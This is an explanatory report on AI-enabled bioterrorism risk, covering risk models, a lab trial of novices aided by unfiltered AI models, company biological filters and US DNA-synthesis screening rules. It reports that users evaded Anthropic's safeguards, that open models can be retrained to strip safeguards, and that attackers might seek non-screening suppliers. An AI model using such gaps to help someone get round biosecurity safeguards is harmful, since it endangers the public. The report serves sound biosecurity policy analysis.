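Luca Righetti reached similar numbers with a simple model in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The model covers only epidemics caused by a lone attacker, and draws on past cases, expert opinion and reference classes. Righetti supposed that AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. In the model, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

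Righetti calculated that this would cause an expected 12,000 additional deaths a year. Dividing that figure by the extra 0.85 percentage points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. In most years nobody would die, so the annual average is a poor prediction of the deaths in any particular year.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave similar medians, with high uncertainty, but they had access to Righetti's report when they did so. The match with the institute's survey is also less exact than it looks, because the survey covered human-caused epidemics in general, while the model leaves out those caused by groups, governments or accidents.

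Both estimates depend on how much AI would help someone do the practical work. A model can answer questions about experiments very well and still be little help to someone who has never worked in a lab.

### A trial with 153 novices

Righetti and colleagues at Active Site, a non-profit research organisation, tested this directly in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. A computer assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters turned off.

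Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond the goal of each task. They had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people succeeded in either group to show that AI was useless. With five successes in the group without AI, about 13 people with AI would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant, so the trial probably wouldn't have detected even a doubling of the success rate.

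Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and those who managed to grow cells did so about six days sooner. AI probably gave people a modest advantage that was rarely enough for them to finish.

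Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it had helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have.

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict them.

| | Success with the internet only | Success with AI as well |
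|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the largest errors, mostly because they overestimated how many beginners would succeed without AI. They expected nearly a third to succeed, perhaps because experts forget how hard their routine work once was. Their estimate of AI's effect, an increase of about 10 percentage points, was close to the superforecasters' 8. There were only 17 virologists, so the gap between the groups is uncertain.

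Forecasters thus expected AI to match virologists on a test at least five years later than it did, and then expected it to help beginners more than it did. Both errors concern the same pathway. Someone who knew only about the first error might conclude that experts underestimate AI and raise every estimate of biological risk, while someone who knew only about the second would lower them all.

### What the trial implies for the risk

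Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and reconsidered how likely an outbreak was in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how they would estimate the risk if a future trial had a different result. The median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. Each additional 10 percentage points of success adds a little over 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. Extrapolating to a success rate of zero gives a risk of about 0.2%, which suggests that these forecasters attribute much of the danger to things other than novices with AI, such as laboratory accidents and skilled attackers.

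In Righetti's model, a 10-point increase in ability adds 0.85 points to the risk, about four times as much as in the other model. Part of the difference arises because Righetti assumed a harder task and also included help with planning an attack. Still, two careful attempts to convert the same kind of evidence into a probability differ this much even without any dispute about the evidence itself.

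A trial like this could also overstate or understate how much AI would help an attacker. The participants had a stocked laboratory and unfiltered models, and an attacker might have neither. But they could work only during the study's hours and had no help from other people, and 40% of those with access to AI never showed the AI a picture, which could have helped it spot what was going wrong. Righetti, writing for METR, added that the trial covers only one danger, and that it would be much harder to test whether AI helps a team of experts design something new.

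### What newer models can do

Four leading AI models came out during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. Their findings were therefore about models that companies had already replaced.

Researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND later read the participants' conversations with AI. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that the models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong materials. Models from 2026 answered more accurately. Many people had attributed the trial's result to tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn only through practice. If bad advice also held the novices back, that obstacle is already smaller, and better models will reduce it further.

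Studies of computer-based tasks show a similar change. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites an OpenAI test of GPT-4 with 100 participants and a RAND exercise, neither of which found that AI gave a significant benefit over the internet alone. In a 2026 study, however, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The review also reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus.

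People who get accurate guidance from AI may still fail to complete the experiment. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected that if somebody repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models, 7% of people with AI would succeed, rising to 11% in 2030. They made those predictions before SecureBio and RAND published their analysis, so the figures may be too low. But the forecasters had just seen that people can overestimate laboratory success when they infer it from good answers.

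### What AI companies have done

Companies began adding safeguards before anyone had run a large laboratory trial. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters intended to block help with biological weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model would give substantial help. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July.

Righetti thinks companies should work this way because good filters take months to build. A company that had waited for the trial's results before starting would have released several models without protection. Using filters early also gives developers time to reduce false alarms, in which a model refuses to answer an ordinary scientific question. However, companies may pay for filters that turn out not to have been needed yet, as the trial suggests was the case in mid-2025.

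The filters are not secure. OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a general method of defeating ChatGPT's biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some users had got round its safeguards, including those that block access from certain regions. It described them as working scientists and didn't claim they meant harm. The incident is good evidence that a determined person can evade the protections, though it does little to show that terrorists are using AI.

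US federal law doesn't require these safeguards. The rules in California and the European Union don't require developers to keep their models private. Some companies publish open models, which users can retrain to remove the safeguards.

### Checking orders for DNA

AI can give advice or design a DNA sequence, but somebody must still make the physical DNA. Scientists usually order it from a company or, increasingly, make it on a benchtop machine in their laboratory. A supplier that checks both the customer and the sequence can therefore stop an attacker, even one using an AI model with no safeguards.

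Some suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for years. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led to a federal framework for screening, issued in 2024. The framework relied mainly on suppliers to declare that they complied. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, many scientists with federal funding were due to start checking their suppliers' compliance on April 26, 2025.

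President Trump had by then revoked the order behind the framework, and in May 2025 he told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They missed the deadline. In a letter of June 24, 2026, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) complained that more than 400 days had passed since that instruction and that it was unclear whether a new framework existed. The same month, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI joined researchers in calling for compulsory screening. They warned that a lack of knowledge had kept bad actors from obtaining biological weapons, and that this barrier could weaken.

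The White House finally published a replacement on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from approved suppliers.
- Approved suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA.
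- They must report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will write the standards and test the screening systems. This is a substantial change because the earlier framework depended mostly on suppliers vouching for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

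### Whether the rules are binding

The policy applies to scientists who take federal money. Those who violate it can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. But the requirements take effect in stages and won't be fully in force until October 2027.

Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that screens nobody. A supplier that sells both to them and to customers covered by the rules may screen everyone, because running two systems is awkward. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut those that do. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt the American rules to keep their American customers, and describes parallel efforts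 in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

Only Congress can extend the requirement to the whole American market. Senate bill S. 3741 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules, but AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its introduction on January 29, 2026. In mid-November NTI was still urging Congress to combine it with a similar House bill, H.R. 10197. If neither passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A future president could also change the November policy as easily as President Trump changed the last one.

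*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, gives several experts' reactions to a new US policy on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to make misuse harder, but thinks parts of it are vague and that orders for short pieces of DNA remain a weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the policy real progress but isn't sure that NIST will have enough money to carry it out.

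AI may also make screening less effective. Most screening compares an order with known dangerous sequences. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST has warned that current tools may fail to recognise new dangerous sequences designed by AI. A screening system that works well in 2027 will therefore need regular improvement.

### How much of the hoped-for reduction is secure

The experts who lowered their estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% were assuming a specific set of precautions. None is fully in place.

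| What the experts assumed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers have to keep their most advanced models private | No US federal law requires it, and some developers publish capable models |
| AI models have safeguards against attempts to get round them | Leading companies have them voluntarily, but users have evaded some |
| Major economies require DNA suppliers to screen all customers and orders | The US requirement covers federally funded buyers, and applies in full from October 2027 |

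Suppose a share s of the predicted reduction is secure. The yearly risk in this scenario would then be

1.25% − s × 0.85%.

If s is a quarter, the risk is about 1.0%, and if s is a half, it is about 0.8%. Nobody has measured s. American law currently guarantees none of the three precautions, so binding rules have probably achieved very little of the reduction so far. Voluntary measures by AI companies and DNA suppliers have probably achieved more, but companies can drop them when money is short or competition increases.

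Covering half the market may also achieve less than half of the benefit, because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. How much less depends on what the attacker knows. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those would catch a dangerous order, 72% of all suppliers would catch it (0.8 × 0.9). An attacker who chose three suppliers at random would then have about a 98% chance of alerting at least one (1 − 0.28³), but an attacker who knew which suppliers to avoid might alert none. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies that leave attackers unsure where an order might get through.

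The scenario with a 1% yearly risk assumes that AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the novice trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 were far from that. The yearly risk is therefore not necessarily 1% now, even though the response is incomplete. There may still be time to finish the precautions before they are badly needed, but governments have already used much of it. The order to replace the 2024 framework is 19 months old, and the replacement is not yet fully in force.

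### What naming the danger achieved

The evidence that people acted because somebody had described the danger is stronger here than in most cases. The 2024 framework came from an executive order about AI, and the companies that called for compulsory screening in 2026 cited AI as their reason. Anthropic added its first strong biological filters in response to what tests implied about its model, not to an attack. However, DNA suppliers were screening orders before language models could help anyone in a laboratory, so some of the protection would exist without any warning about AI.

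As with the quiet start to the year 2000, the lack of an AI-assisted epidemic so far is almost no evidence that these measures work. Suppose someone began by thinking that yearly risks of 1.5% and 0.4% were equally likely. After ten years without an epidemic, they would be only 53% confident in the lower one. Ruling out a constant yearly risk of 1.5% with 95% confidence would take about 200 years without an epidemic, and AI will change long before then.

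Tests can provide evidence much sooner. Officials can send suppliers orders that imitate dangerous ones, companies can pay outsiders to attack their filters, and researchers can repeat the novice trial with each generation of models. Righetti proposes running such a trial every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, and the main obstacle to running more is finding people who can organise them. NIST is due to test suppliers and screening systems under the November policy, though it may have to keep some results private so that attackers can't use them to choose where to order.
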